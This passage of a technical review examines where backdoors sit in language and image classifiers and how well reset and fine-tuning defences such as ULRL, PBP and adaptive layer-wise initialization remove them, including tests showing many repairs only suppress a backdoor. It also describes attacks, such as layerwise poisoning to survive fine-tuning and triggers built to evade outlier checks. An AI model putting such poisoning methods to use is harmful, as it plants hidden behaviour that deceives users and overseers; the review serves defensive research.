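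In layer 15 of the 8B model, deleting directions from the residual stream cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. For a second trigger, which switches the output to German, the share that continued in German fell from 92% to zero. Some directions in the attention outputs of the same layer identified triggered prompts perfectly, but deleting them did not reduce the French output. When directions were deleted from the residual stream after the last layer, the French rate was slightly higher, at 77% instead of 71%. By that point, earlier computation has already determined that the output will be French, and the directions mostly reflect that result.

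The best place to intervene also differed between two backdoors in the same network. In the 1B model, deleting directions in layers 2 to 8 lowered the French rate by at least 80 points. The largest drop for German was 68 points, from deleting directions in layer 11.

This is good evidence that a direction can control a backdoor, but it doesn't show which weights to reset. Deleting a direction blocks the signal while the model runs but doesn't change the weights that produce it. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a method by Yu and colleagues that also leaves the weights unchanged. The method finds the attention heads with the largest effect on a backdoor and derives a single "backdoor vector" from them. Adding this vector to the activations strengthens the backdoor, and subtracting it weakens it.

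### Do a few attention heads hold the backdoor?

Attention heads are an obvious place to look for a backdoor because only they can move information between positions in a transformer. Unless the trigger is at the position where the model produces its answer, some head has to move information about the trigger to that position. We should therefore expect unusual attention to a trigger no matter which part of the network stores the response to it.

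Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, found that the attention heads that switched their focus to a backdoor's trigger were mostly in the last three layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model. The experiments used hundreds of clean and backdoored versions of BERT trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. In the backdoored versions, heads that normally focused on a meaningful word or a punctuation mark switched to the trigger when it appeared. Among the models trained on IMDB film reviews, 86% of the backdoored models had at least one punctuation-focused head that did this, compared with 1% of the clean ones.

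Removing all of these late heads raised accuracy on triggered reviews by 22 to 32 points, depending on the dataset. The triggers had originally worked at least 96.8% of the time, so about two thirds or more of the triggered reviews would still get the wrong label. The late heads therefore carry only part of the backdoor's effect.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, found that triggers also make the attention patterns of different heads unusually similar. They planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama 2 and recorded how much attention each head paid to every prompt token while the model wrote its answer. They compared pairs of heads by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. The table shows the similarity that only the top 1% of pairs exceeded.

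| Backdoor | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (inserted words) | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| HiddenKiller (sentence structure) | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| CBA (several triggers combined) | 0.930 | 0.995 |

Jin and colleagues think that many heads focus on the trigger because it is the simplest clue to the required answer. These figures come only from backdoored models, so the triggered text might also make heads more alike in a clean model.

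Their repair makes the attention of suspicious heads more like that of safe ones, then fine-tunes the suspicious heads at a much lower learning rate than the others. For BadNets on a BERT review classifier, it lowered the ASR from 99.67% to 11.23%, while the fine-tuning step alone left it at 53.37%. Changing the suspicious heads clearly helped, but it may only have stopped them from detecting the trigger, with the learned response still stored elsewhere. The method also needs a triggered input to find the suspicious heads, so the defender has to catch one first.

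### A critical layer that moved

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, found much larger effects from ablating single heads. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had a backdoor that made it begin its answers with "Aha" when the prompt contained "Current year 2024". They then added two backdoors of their own, triggered by "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which made the model answer "What can I say". To ablate a head, they forced it to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens.

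Ablating one head in a critical layer lowered the attack success rate by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the head and the trigger. The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative reductions, but the two should be the same for the original trigger, which worked every time in the paper's main tests. The drops for that trigger ranged from 39.8% to 43.2% before the team added the new backdoors. Afterwards, they averaged 93.59%, and the critical layer had moved from layer 18 to layer 4, which the new backdoors used.

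A second model showed a similar shift. An attacker had poisoned it through training on human feedback, so that the word "CalatheaOrnata" made it answer harmful requests. Before the team added its own backdoors, ablating one head in layer 5 or layer 11 lowered the attack success rate by 97% on average, compared with 19% to 28% in layers 4, 6 and 7. Afterward, the drop was 85% to 96% in layers 4, 6 and 7, and only about 20% in layers 5 and 11.

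These results are poor evidence that single heads store the backdoor. Removing almost any head in layer 5 or layer 11 disabled it, whereas removing one head would cause only a small drop if each stored a separate share. It seems more likely that the backdoor depends on a series of steps and fails when any of them is disturbed. Lin and colleagues also don't report Qwen's accuracy on clean text during the ablations, so general damage to the model may explain some of the drop.

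It is also unclear whether the original backdoor moved to another layer. The team reports that the original trigger now tends to produce the new backdoors' response, so the later test may have measured the new backdoors' path through the model while the attacker's old weights remained in place, unused. Either way, a defender who identified layer 18 before the further training and reset it afterward would have picked the wrong layer.

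The method added known backdoors to merge the unknown one with them, then used training to remove the combined response. Afterward, the attack success rate averaged 4.41% across three language models.

### Training a backdoor into the early layers

Li and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can choose which layers hold the backdoor. They wanted a backdoor in BERT that would survive after a user downloaded the model and fine-tuned it on clean text. They found that ordinary poisoning, which computes its loss from the last layer's output, puts the backdoor mostly in the upper layers, where fine-tuning can remove it.

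Their attack, layerwise weight poisoning, applies the loss at every layer. BERT keeps a summary of the text at a special first token. With h_i for this summary of a clean text at layer i, h̃_i for the same text with a trigger, and F for one classifier shared by all layers, the attack minimizes

Σ_i [ ℓ(F(h_i), y) + ℓ(F(h̃_i), t) ]

Even the first layers must now produce a summary that points to the target class t when the trigger is present. The paper's printed formula swaps the clean and triggered texts, evidently by mistake.

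Later fine-tuning changes the early layers less because they mostly contain general knowledge of language, which already suits the new task. The later layers do more task-specific work, so they change more. The triggers were also rare fragments such as "cf" and "bb", and if a fragment never occurs in the clean text, the weights that represent it get no gradient.

The evidence for this is indirect, because it measures how much of the backdoor remains at each layer rather than how far the weights moved. After fine-tuning, the team applied the classifier to each layer's summary and found that the trigger's effect had faded only in the top few layers.

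The next table shows how often, as a percentage, one inserted trigger flipped the label after clean fine-tuning. SST-2 contains short excerpts from film reviews, and IMDB contains full reviews. Lingspam and Enron are spam-filtering datasets. RIPPLe is an earlier attack designed to survive fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned on | Poisoned on | Never poisoned | Ordinary poisoning | RIPPLe | Layerwise poisoning |
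|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 8.9 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 51.0 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 8.6 | 17.7 | 24.5 | 44.0 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 8.6 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 0.7 | 82.1 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| Lingspam | Enron | 0.7 | 44.2 | 36.2 | 79.2 |
| Enron | Enron | 0.4 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 48.4 |
| Enron | Lingspam | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Layerwise poisoning did clearly better in five of the eight cases. It failed when the attacker had poisoned the model on Lingspam and the user fine-tuned it on Enron, and it barely worked on IMDB after poisoning on SST-2. The length of the IMDB reviews was part of the problem, since inserting ten triggers instead of one raised the flip rate from 15.0% to 55.7%.

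The advantage also depends on the user's learning rate. The results in the table come from fine-tuning at 2.5 to 5 times the learning rate used for poisoning. On SST-2, all three attacks survived fine-tuning at the attacker's rate, so even a backdoor in the upper layers can survive fine-tuning at a low learning rate.

Resetting the top layers would probably not remove a layerwise backdoor, because the layers below would still turn a triggered positive review into a summary that looks negative. The new top layers would learn from clean text to classify such summaries as negative, so the backdoor would work again. Jin and colleagues describe Re-init, a 2023 defence that resets the higher layers, as ineffective against this attack, but their experiments included neither the defence nor the attack.

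### Can "reset the top layers" be a safe rule?

No fixed rule for choosing which layers to reset is safe against an attacker who knows the rule. Li and colleagues moved the backdoor to lower layers of the same model just by changing the poisoning loss. Resetting the top layers is more reasonable against an attacker who uses ordinary poisoning, at least for BERT-like classifiers, where Li and colleagues found the backdoor mostly in the upper layers. Lyu's results support this only in part. Most of the attention heads that switched their focus to the trigger were near the top, but removing all of these heads left most of the backdoor's effect in place.

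The network's architecture probably matters too, but the evidence is less clear. Feature shift tuning failed on VGG19-BN when it changed only the last of several linear layers, so "the head" can mean different things in different networks. Results on depth differed between Lyu's BERT models and Gaperon, but so did how and when the attacker planted the backdoor. For image networks, Lyu cites an earlier finding that backdoors tend to create shortcuts between neurons in shallow and deep layers, which would not fit a rule based on depth.

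The effect of the poisoning rate on a backdoor's location is the least certain. Min and colleagues found that retraining only the head removed backdoors when the poisoning rate was high but not when it was low. This could mean that the location changes with the rate, or only that clean training corrects the old head more after heavy poisoning. None of the localization experiments in language models varied the rate.

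A defender could instead inspect each network and reset whatever looks suspicious. But the Gaperon studies all relied on known triggers, and Jin and colleagues' method needs at least one triggered input. A defender who has only clean data must find the suspicious parts from how the network behaves on that data.

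## Can the reset be limited to suspicious neurons or layers?

A defender can often remove a backdoor by resetting only part of the network, which can reduce clean accuracy much less than resetting the whole output head. But it is difficult to choose that part without knowing the trigger. Unlearn and relearn (ULRL) looks for suspicious output neurons. Adaptive layer-wise initialization replaces a random share of the weights in every layer. PBP, a defence for malware detectors, adds noise to all the weights and then singles out a few of them during fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, random selection worked nearly as well as targeted selection, although no experiment compared the two directly.

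### How ULRL works

Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, designed ULRL for image classifiers. It works on output neurons, each of which consists of one class's weight vector in the head plus a bias. The method has six steps:

1. Save the network's weights.
2. Train all the weights on the clean set by gradient ascent, which raises the loss instead of lowering it, until accuracy on that set falls below 20%.
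3. Measure how much each output neuron's weights changed, and flag the neurons that changed far more than the rest.
4. Restore the saved weights. Step 2 only served to find the suspicious neurons.
5. Give the flagged neurons new random weights and set their biases to zero. The random weights follow He initialization, which scales them to the number of inputs. With 512 features, they lie between −0.0625 and 0.0625.
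6. Fine-tune the whole network on the clean set, with a penalty on the flagged neurons alone.

Step 3 uses the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of the neurons' changes from their median. If the ten changes have a median of 5 and a typical distance of 1, a neuron that changed by 12 is seven typical distances away, which is above ULRL's threshold of 3.5.

In step 6, the network minimizes

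clean loss + α Σ cosine(w_i, w_i,old)

where the sum runs over the flagged neurons i. Like the penalties of FST and D3, this one favours weights that point opposite to the old ones. The cosine ignores length, so ULRL needs no rescaling step.

### Why would the target class stand out?

Min, Pham and Sun argue that gradient ascent changes the backdoor's weights most because strengthening them is an easy way to make the network misclassify clean images.

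The gradient suggests a simpler account. Each step of gradient ascent changes the weights of class c by the learning rate times

Σ (p_c − y_c) φ(x)

where p_c and y_c are the predicted and correct probabilities of class c, and the sum runs over the clean images. Suppose the failing network starts calling everything "airplane". The airplane neuron then gains the features of all the images from the other nine classes, while every other neuron loses only the features of its own images. If the features are non-negative and similar in size, the airplane neuron changes about nine times as much as any other. ULRL would therefore flag the class that attracts the most errors, and a backdoor probably makes the target class a likely candidate. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* finds the target class in much the same way.

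Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide some direct evidence for the ranking in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*. They applied gradient ascent to clean images and, separately, to triggered ones. For all four attacks they show, the neurons in the last convolutional layer that changed most in one case also tended to change most in the other. A defender can only run the clean version, but it seems to identify many of the same neurons.

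### A Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10

In the paper's worked example, a PreAct-ResNet18 with a Blended backdoor (10% poisoning rate, target class 0, airplane) had a clean accuracy of 93.47% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.92%. Gradient ascent lowered test accuracy to 27.98% after one pass over the clean set and to 4.18% after two. The second figure is below the 10% expected from random guessing, so the network was systematically giving wrong answers.

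ULRL flagged neurons 0 and 6, with reported changes of 23.20 and 12.43. Neuron 0 corresponds to airplane, the target class. Neuron 6 corresponds to frog, which has no special role in this attack. ULRL may have flagged it because gradient ascent pushes the model to misclassify images, and airplane images can only be misclassified as a class other than airplane.

The two flagged neurons each have 512 weights and one bias, so the reset replaced 1,026 numbers, a fifth of the head. After three passes of retraining, the ASR was 28.09%. By the eighth pass it was 0.49%, with a test accuracy of 90.43%, and further training changed little.

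The choice of neuron matters. In the three-feature example from the discussion of FST, one weight in the airplane neuron links the patch to "airplane". Resetting that neuron replaces the weight with a small random number, so the backdoor fails. If ULRL flagged only the frog neuron, clean training would rebuild that neuron's weight for frog features, and the patched frog would still score 5 for airplane and about 3 for frog.

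### ULRL and FST with 1% clean data

ULRL left a lower average ASR than FST on all four datasets that Min, Pham and Sun tested with PreAct-ResNet18. The clean set was 1% of the training data, and the poisoning rate was 10%. The table gives the average ASR in per cent and the average change in clean accuracy in percentage points. The last column leaves out the Blind attack, for reasons explained below.

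| Dataset | Method | ASR | Accuracy change | Accuracy change without Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FST | 11.44 | +0.76 | +0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | ULRL | 1.23 | +0.66 | −0.09 |
| GTSRB | FST | 7.44 | −4.40 | −9.12 |
| GTSRB | ULRL | 2.54 | +5.18 | −0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | FST | 0.49 | −18.70 | −21.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | ULRL | 0.00 | +2.26 | −0.93 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | FST | 3.14 | −26.53 | −32.67 |
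| Tiny-ImageNet | ULRL | 0.00 | +4.57 | −1.68 |

(The individual CIFAR-10 results for ULRL average 1.32%, not the printed 1.23%.)

ULRL's gains in average accuracy come from networks that were badly trained to begin with. The Blind attack tampers with the code that computes the training loss, and its networks started with a clean accuracy of only 43.92% on CIFAR-100 and 2.04% on Tiny-ImageNet. ULRL raised these figures by 24.60 and 54.53 points, but any competent fine-tuning would improve such networks. For the other attacks, accuracy changed by between -2.7 and about +1 points on CIFAR-100 and fell by 0.8 to 4.9 points on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it fell by 1.6 to 2.7 points for BadNets, Blended, SSBA, TrojanNN and the low-frequency attack, but rose by about four points for LC and SIG, whose networks had started at about 84.5%.

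Too little training probably explains much of FST's large accuracy losses. Min, Pham and Sun kept FST's published learning rate and number of passes but used a smaller clean set and larger batches. On Tiny-ImageNet, this left about 60 updates to train a new head for 200 classes, whereas the original experiments used more than 2,000 and started from a pretrained Swin. The comparison therefore supports keeping the unflagged neurons when clean data is scarce, but it does not show how FST would perform with settings suited to the task. FST's low ASRs on Tiny-ImageNet are also weaker evidence of success than they seem, because its accuracy after the repair was only about 20% to 25% for most attacks.

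ULRL's results on GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet provide almost no evidence about the effect of its penalty. With PreAct-ResNet18, α was 0.7 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.001 on the other three datasets, where the learning rate was also lower. A rough calculation from the published settings suggests the penalty could turn a flagged neuron by less than a tenth of a degree on those three, so ULRL is in effect a partial reset followed by ordinary fine-tuning there. On CIFAR-10, the penalty is strong enough to turn a flagged neuron most of the way from perpendicular to opposite.

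### Where ULRL fails

After ULRL, the LC attack still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 11.56% on CIFAR-10, and the Blind attack had one of 22.83% on GTSRB. Min, Pham and Sun found that doubling the clean set to 2% removed the LC backdoor, and they recommend a higher learning rate for Blind. A real defender cannot measure the ASR, so they would not know that either change was needed.

The results were much weaker on VGG19-BN. On CIFAR-10, ULRL left an average ASR of 12.66%, with ASRs of 36.93% for SSBA and 25.72% for WaNet. FST did worse, with an average of 46.18%. On GTSRB, FST removed every backdoor but lost about 14 points of accuracy, while ULRL left ASRs of 34.21% for Blended and 40.20% for SSBA. A likely reason for ULRL's weaker results is that it examines only the last of this network's linear layers.

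ULRL also did not reliably remove the low-frequency, WaNet, SSBA and Input-aware backdoors when it had only 50 or 100 clean CIFAR-10 images. The team suspects that gradient ascent on so few images picks out the wrong neurons. They tested ULRL only at a 10% poisoning rate, so the results do not cover low rates.

An attacker could avoid the outlier test with a trigger that shifts every class to the next one, so that airplanes are classified as cars and cars as birds. No single output neuron would necessarily stand out. If ULRL flags no neurons, it resets nothing and applies no penalty, which leaves only vanilla fine-tuning.

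### Ranking the neurons in every layer

Finding a backdoor in the feature extractor requires searching beyond the head. TSBD, a method from Lin, Liu and colleagues, uses the same gradient ascent on clean images but ranks neurons throughout the network. It selects the 15% of neurons that changed most and, within this group, zeroes the 70% of weights that changed most. It then fine-tunes the network with an extra penalty on large gradients.

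With a 5% clean set and 10% poisoning, TSBD lowered the average ASR of eight attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.29% to 2.18%, while vanilla fine-tuning lowered it to 34.75%. TSBD also raised clean accuracy from 91.34% to 91.70%.

Zeroing selected weights preserved more clean accuracy than zeroing whole neurons. After enough zeroing to bring the ASR close to zero, and before any fine-tuning, clean accuracy was 81% to 83% with selected weights but 70% to 76% with whole neurons. This suggests that many of the suspicious neurons also help classify ordinary images.

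The fine-tuning method also matters. After the selected weights were set to zero, vanilla fine-tuning raised the ASR again, to between 1.69% and 7.6% for the four attacks tested. Fine-tuning with the gradient penalty raised it only to between 1.37% and 2.64%.

The ranking identified the neurons that respond to the trigger more accurately than four earlier measures did. But for BadNets and Blended, the ASR stayed very low whether TSBD selected 1% or 90% of the neurons. Selecting 90% excludes few neurons, so success at that setting cannot depend on finding the right ones.

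### Resetting a random share of every layer

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, do without a search. Their method, adaptive layer-wise initialization, makes a copy of the suspect network and replaces a randomly chosen share of the weights in each layer with fresh random ones. On a ResNet-18, the shares are:

| Part of the network | Share of weights replaced |
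|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 1% |
| Blocks 1 and 2 | 1% each |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | 3% each |
| Blocks 5 and 6 | 9% each |
| Blocks 7 and 8 | 27% each |
| Output head | 10% |

This comes to about a fifth of all the weights, because the late blocks are the largest. The shares grow with depth because resetting early layers destroys basic features that the later layers need.

The damaged copy, called the student, then learns to imitate the suspect network, its teacher, on clean images. This is knowledge distillation. Both networks turn their scores z into probabilities

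p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where T is a temperature. A higher T makes the probabilities more even, so the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher considers plausible. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The images need no labels. They also contain no trigger, so the teacher has no occasion to demonstrate the backdoor.

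Pang and colleagues tested their defense against six attacks, using 14 backdoored networks per attack and 2,500 unlabeled images. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.18% to 3.74%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.74% to 91.59%. On GTSRB, the average ASR fell from 97.48% to 0.54%, and clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Standard fine-tuning with labels left average ASRs of 21.31% on CIFAR-10 and 54.87% on GTSRB.

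If each of these backdoors depended on a single weight in the head, replacing a random 10% of the weights would miss it nine times out of ten. The low average suggests the backdoors depended on many weights. Random damage then weakens the response to the trigger, and restoring that response would not lower the student's loss on clean images.

Choosing each layer's share carefully helped little. The next table compares three ways of spreading the same total over the layers on CIFAR-10, with values in per cent.

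| Share of weights replaced | Average ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with depth | 3.74 | 91.59 |
| Equal in all layers | 3.87 | 91.39 |
| Shrinks with depth | 2.11 | 86.30 |

A defender who puts most of the reset into the early layers loses about five points of accuracy but still removes the backdoor. The method is therefore fairly safe against a wrong guess about where the backdoor is, at least for these attacks, where none of the attackers tried to put it where the reset would miss it.

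The choice of images matters more. When the student of a CIFAR-10 network was trained on traffic signs instead, accuracy fell to 82.59% and the WaNet backdoor still had an ASR of 83.89%. With Tiny-ImageNet images, accuracy was 91.06%, but Blended still had an ASR of 61.75%. Adding more such images sometimes raised the ASR for Blended, SIG and WaNet. The team suspects that some downloaded pictures contain slight noise resembling these triggers, which would lead the teacher to pass on the backdoor.

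The teacher caused another problem at high poisoning rates. With BadNets, the ASR after the repair rose from 3.0% at a 10% poisoning rate to 19.3% at 20%, whereas the ASR after vanilla fine-tuning fell slightly, from 9.7% to 6.8%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the student inherits the teacher's general bias towards the target class, which true labels would correct.

### PBP for malware classifiers

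A malware classifier labels programs as benign or malicious, and an attacker wants malware carrying the trigger to pass as benign. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) found in *PBP* that head resets and FST often failed on malware classifiers. They also observed that after a change to the weights, clean fine-tuning "often converges back to the backdoored function".

PBP, short for post-training backdoor purification, tries to block that return in four steps:

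1. Train a new network from scratch on the clean set. Besides classifying the programs, it must match the mean and variance of the suspect network's activations in each layer.
2. In each layer, select the 5% of positions with the largest gradients during this training. They form the neuron mask, and PBP discards the new network.
3. Add random Gaussian noise to all the weights of the suspect network, which gives fine-tuning a new starting point.
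4. Fine-tune on the clean set. In every other round, reverse the gradient's sign for the masked positions, so that these weights move to raise the loss while the others move to lower it.

The mask relies on the doubtful assumption that a network copying the suspect's activation statistics will reveal which neurons the backdoor uses. Those statistics include the poisoned training examples, but at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the examples can have only a small effect on a layer's mean. The new network could also use its neurons in a different order, and then the mask would mark the wrong neurons in the suspect. Matching the statistics neuron by neuron makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two neurons with different functions can have the same mean and variance.

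The team tested Windows programs from the EMBER dataset and Android apps from AndroZoo. On EMBER, the attacker built the trigger from feature values that already make a program look benign. On AndroZoo, the attacker used Jigsaw Puzzle, an attack that protects only one family of malware. The table gives the ASR in per cent with a clean set of 10%.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Before repair | FT-init | FE-tuning | FST | PBP |
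|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.5% | 99.23 | 99.27 | 99.50 | 99.61 | 17.83 |
| EMBER | 5% | 99.43 | 99.91 | 99.82 | 99.76 | 17.58 |
| AndroZoo | 0.5% | 82.91 | 82.36 | 70.38 | 81.12 | 3.83 |
| AndroZoo | 1% | 99.90 | 98.62 | 97.07 | 98.76 | 13.26 |
| AndroZoo | 2% | 99.45 | 56.23 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 4.73 |
| AndroZoo | 5% | 99.72 | 99.90 | 56.09 | 1.90 | 0.89 |

PBP lowered clean accuracy by about two points in most cases. On AndroZoo, 20 more passes of ordinary fine-tuning recovered 0.7 to 1.4 points without bringing the backdoor back, as the ASR stayed below 9%.

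On EMBER, a clean network never trained on the trigger already had an ASR of 70.19%, so removing the backdoor perfectly would bring the ASR down to about that level. PBP went far below it, which is useful protection but goes beyond removing the backdoor. It did this by making the classifier more likely to label programs malicious, which also produced more false alarms on benign ones.

With a 1% clean set on AndroZoo, PBP kept the ASR at 4% or below, but clean accuracy fell from about 98.6% to between 91.3% and 95.7%. About 90% of the apps in this dataset are benign, so a classifier that labels every app benign would be about 90% accurate, close to the 91.3% result.

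PBP has no clear advantage over FST on images. FST left the lower ASR in eight of 12 tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. On VGG19-BN, PBP did better against the Blended attack, leaving an ASR of 4.6% to 10.3%, compared with 24% to 29% for FST.

### What does the defender have to guess?

Each method replaces knowledge of the trigger with assumptions about the network or the clean data, and the failures follow from those assumptions.

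| Method | What must be right | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| ULRL | The flagged output neurons include those the backdoor needs, and changing the head is enough | The old weights stay in place, or the extractor still gives triggered images the target's features |
| Adaptive layer-wise initialization | The shares are large enough and not concentrated in early layers, and the images suit the network and do not resemble the trigger | Accuracy falls, or the student learns the backdoor from its teacher |
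| PBP | The mask has the right size and position, and the clean set resembles the training data | The backdoor survives, or the repair damages ordinary classification |

PBP's results changed most abruptly with the makeup of its clean set. When the AndroZoo clean set covered only three malware families, the attack success rate (ASR) after the repair was 100%, compared with 0.62% for about 30 families. Reducing the malware to about 1% of the clean set left an ASR of 49.15%, compared with 0.14% when there were four malicious apps for every hundred benign ones. Selecting only 0.1% of the positions for the mask left the backdoor working, while selecting 15% hurt accuracy.

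A defender who resets too much will see clean accuracy fall, but resetting the wrong neurons may leave accuracy normal and the backdoor working. This happened with SSBA on VGG19-BN, where ULRL left a clean accuracy of 86.5% and an ASR of 36.93%. Resetting too much is therefore the safer error, provided there is enough clean data to repair the damage. Adaptive layer-wise initialization takes this approach, and it also lowered the ASR from 90.0% to 7.2% for a BadNets trigger that moves every class to another one.

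## Is the backdoor erased or only suppressed?

Many repairs that bring the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero only suppress the backdoor. The network can still detect the trigger, and a few triggered examples are enough to connect the trigger to the target class again. Feature shift tuning (FST) failed a direct test for this. Nobody seems to have published such a test for D3 or ULRL.

### What a low attack success rate leaves out

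The attack success rate (ASR) measures only a network's outputs, so it can't distinguish an erased backdoor from a suppressed one. A network with an erased backdoor can't detect the patch, while one with a suppressed backdoor still detects it but has a head that no longer turns this into a high airplane score. Both networks can classify every patched frog as a frog.

The three-feature example from the discussion of FST shows why it matters whether a backdoor is erased or only suppressed. The repaired extractor still separated patched frogs, at (3, 0, 5), from clean ones, at (3, 0, 0). Only the reversed head, with weights (−1, 0, −1) for airplane and (0, −1, 0) for frog, stopped the backdoor.

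Suppose we now train only the head for one gradient step, with a learning rate of 0.15, on a single patched frog labelled "airplane". The weights become about (−0.55, 0, −0.25) for airplane and (−0.45, −1, −0.75) for frog. The patched frog now scores −2.9 for airplane and −5.1 for frog, so the backdoor works again. The network still classifies clean frogs and airplanes correctly.

In a network that never had the backdoor, patched and clean frog images might both map to (3, 0, 0). No head could then separate them, so the extractor would first have to learn to detect the patch, which takes more training.

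### The retuning test

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), a team that largely overlaps with the one behind FST, used this difference in speed to measure whether a backdoor remained. They retrained repaired networks for five passes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Between one and ten of these carried the trigger and the target label, and the rest were ordinary training images that kept clean accuracy high. If a repaired network regains the backdoor much faster than a clean network learns it, some of the backdoor was probably still there.

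The test's two controls are a network that was never poisoned and a poisoned network after exact repair. Exact repair means fine-tuning the network on images that all have their true labels, with the attacker's real trigger added to 10% of them. A real defender doesn't have the trigger, so exact repair is only a reference.

The team had to use very few triggered images: five for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC. With ten BadNets images, even the clean network would have learned much of the backdoor, making the comparison meaningless.

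The table shows the ASR in per cent for ResNet-18 at a poisoning rate of 5%. The BTI-DBF defence reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

| Network | Average before retuning | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | LC after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.72 | 0.20 | 8.12 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 2.73 |
| Exact repair | 1.34 | 1.08 | 4.93 | 2.47 | 0.41 | 2.22 |
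| ANP | 1.48 | 100 | 54.93 | 82.74 | 97.92 | 83.90 |
| FT-SAM | 3.02 | 100 | 78.93 | 72.20 | 97.91 | 87.26 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.55 | 100 | 99.80 | 68.57 | 99.97 | 92.09 |
| FST | 0.66 | 100 | 99.87 | 85.53 | 90.36 | 93.94 |
| I-BAU | 2.88 | 100 | 100 | 93.99 | 99.29 | 98.32 |

FST had the lowest ASR of the five ordinary repairs before retuning and the second highest afterwards. For the Blended attack, one triggered image among 1,000 raised FST's ASR from 0.81% to 99.87%. Across several networks, datasets and poisoning rates, retuning brought the average ASR back to about 85% in models repaired with FST and 82% in models pruned with ANP.

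There were exceptions. At a 1% poisoning rate, the Blended backdoor's ASR stayed at 0.82% after ANP and retuning, though BadNets returned to 87.11%. With I-BAU on ResNet-50, BadNets stayed at 17.94% but Blended returned to 98.49%. An ordinary repair can remove one backdoor thoroughly and leave another almost intact, and the ASR before retuning does not show the difference.

### Interpolating back towards the poisoned model

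To find out why exact repair holds, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the poisoned and repaired networks:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W_poisoned + t·W_repaired

At t = 1 this is the repaired network, and at t = 0.2 the poisoned network contributes 80% of every weight. The team measured the ASR along this line without any further training. (The D3 experiment followed a similar line but continued past the fine-tuned weights.)

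After ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% at points where the poisoned network contributed more than half of the weights. After exact repair, it was at most 2% at the same points and stayed low until the poisoned share passed 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop too early, as soon as the backdoor stops working, so retuning can easily push the weights back.

These curves don't separate how far a repair moves the weights from how quickly its direction damages the backdoor, because t is a fraction of the path, not a distance. Suppose that, in one direction, the backdoor stops working 3 units from the poisoned weights. A repair that travels 6 units in that direction disables the backdoor at t = 0.5, and one that travels 15 units disables it at t = 0.2. But a 6-unit repair in another direction would also disable it at t = 0.2 if the backdoor stopped working after 1.2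 units in that direction.

Retuning also doesn't have to follow the straight line. When the team interpolated between an exactly repaired network and an ordinarily repaired one, the ASR stayed low all the way. By this measure both lie in the same safe region, yet only one resisted retuning. Cheng and Amiri give a similar warning about unlearning in general. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, they found that models in the same low-loss region differed substantially on privacy measures.

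### Why was FST's distance not enough?

FST did not do well in the retuning test, even though it forces its head far from the old one. This suggests that distance from the poisoned weights is not enough to erase a backdoor.

One explanation is that FST pushes the wrong layers away from the poisoned model. Its penalty acts only on the head's 5,120 weights, out of about 11 million in the network, and the extractor changes only as far as the clean loss requires. Exact repair has no penalty on the weights, but it trains both the extractor and the head on the trigger.

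FST may also have moved the head less than its objective suggests. The team used an α of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, half the 2023 value. If the new head were the exact opposite of the old one, the mixed head at t = 0.5 would be zero and accuracy would drop to chance. But the team found almost no rise in clean error between the poisoned and repaired networks, so the head had probably turned only part of the way toward the opposite direction.

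Distance over the whole network seems to matter more. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then used several unlearning methods to make it forget 500 unusual airplane images. Accuracy on those images fell to around 50%, about the same as in a network trained without them. They then fine-tuned the networks for ten passes on only the other training images. With several methods, accuracy on the forgotten images returned to almost 100%, while the network trained without them stayed at about 50%.

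The methods that moved the weights furthest resisted this best. One that did particularly well added random noise to every weight before fine-tuning. Another rewarded distance from the original weights over the whole network, much as D3 does for a few layers. Both had some of the lowest test accuracies. A third method, which created a barrier of high loss between the old and new weights but moved them less, resisted less. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore consider distance a better predictor of resistance than the loss barrier found by interpolating between the weights, and leave open which layers matter most.

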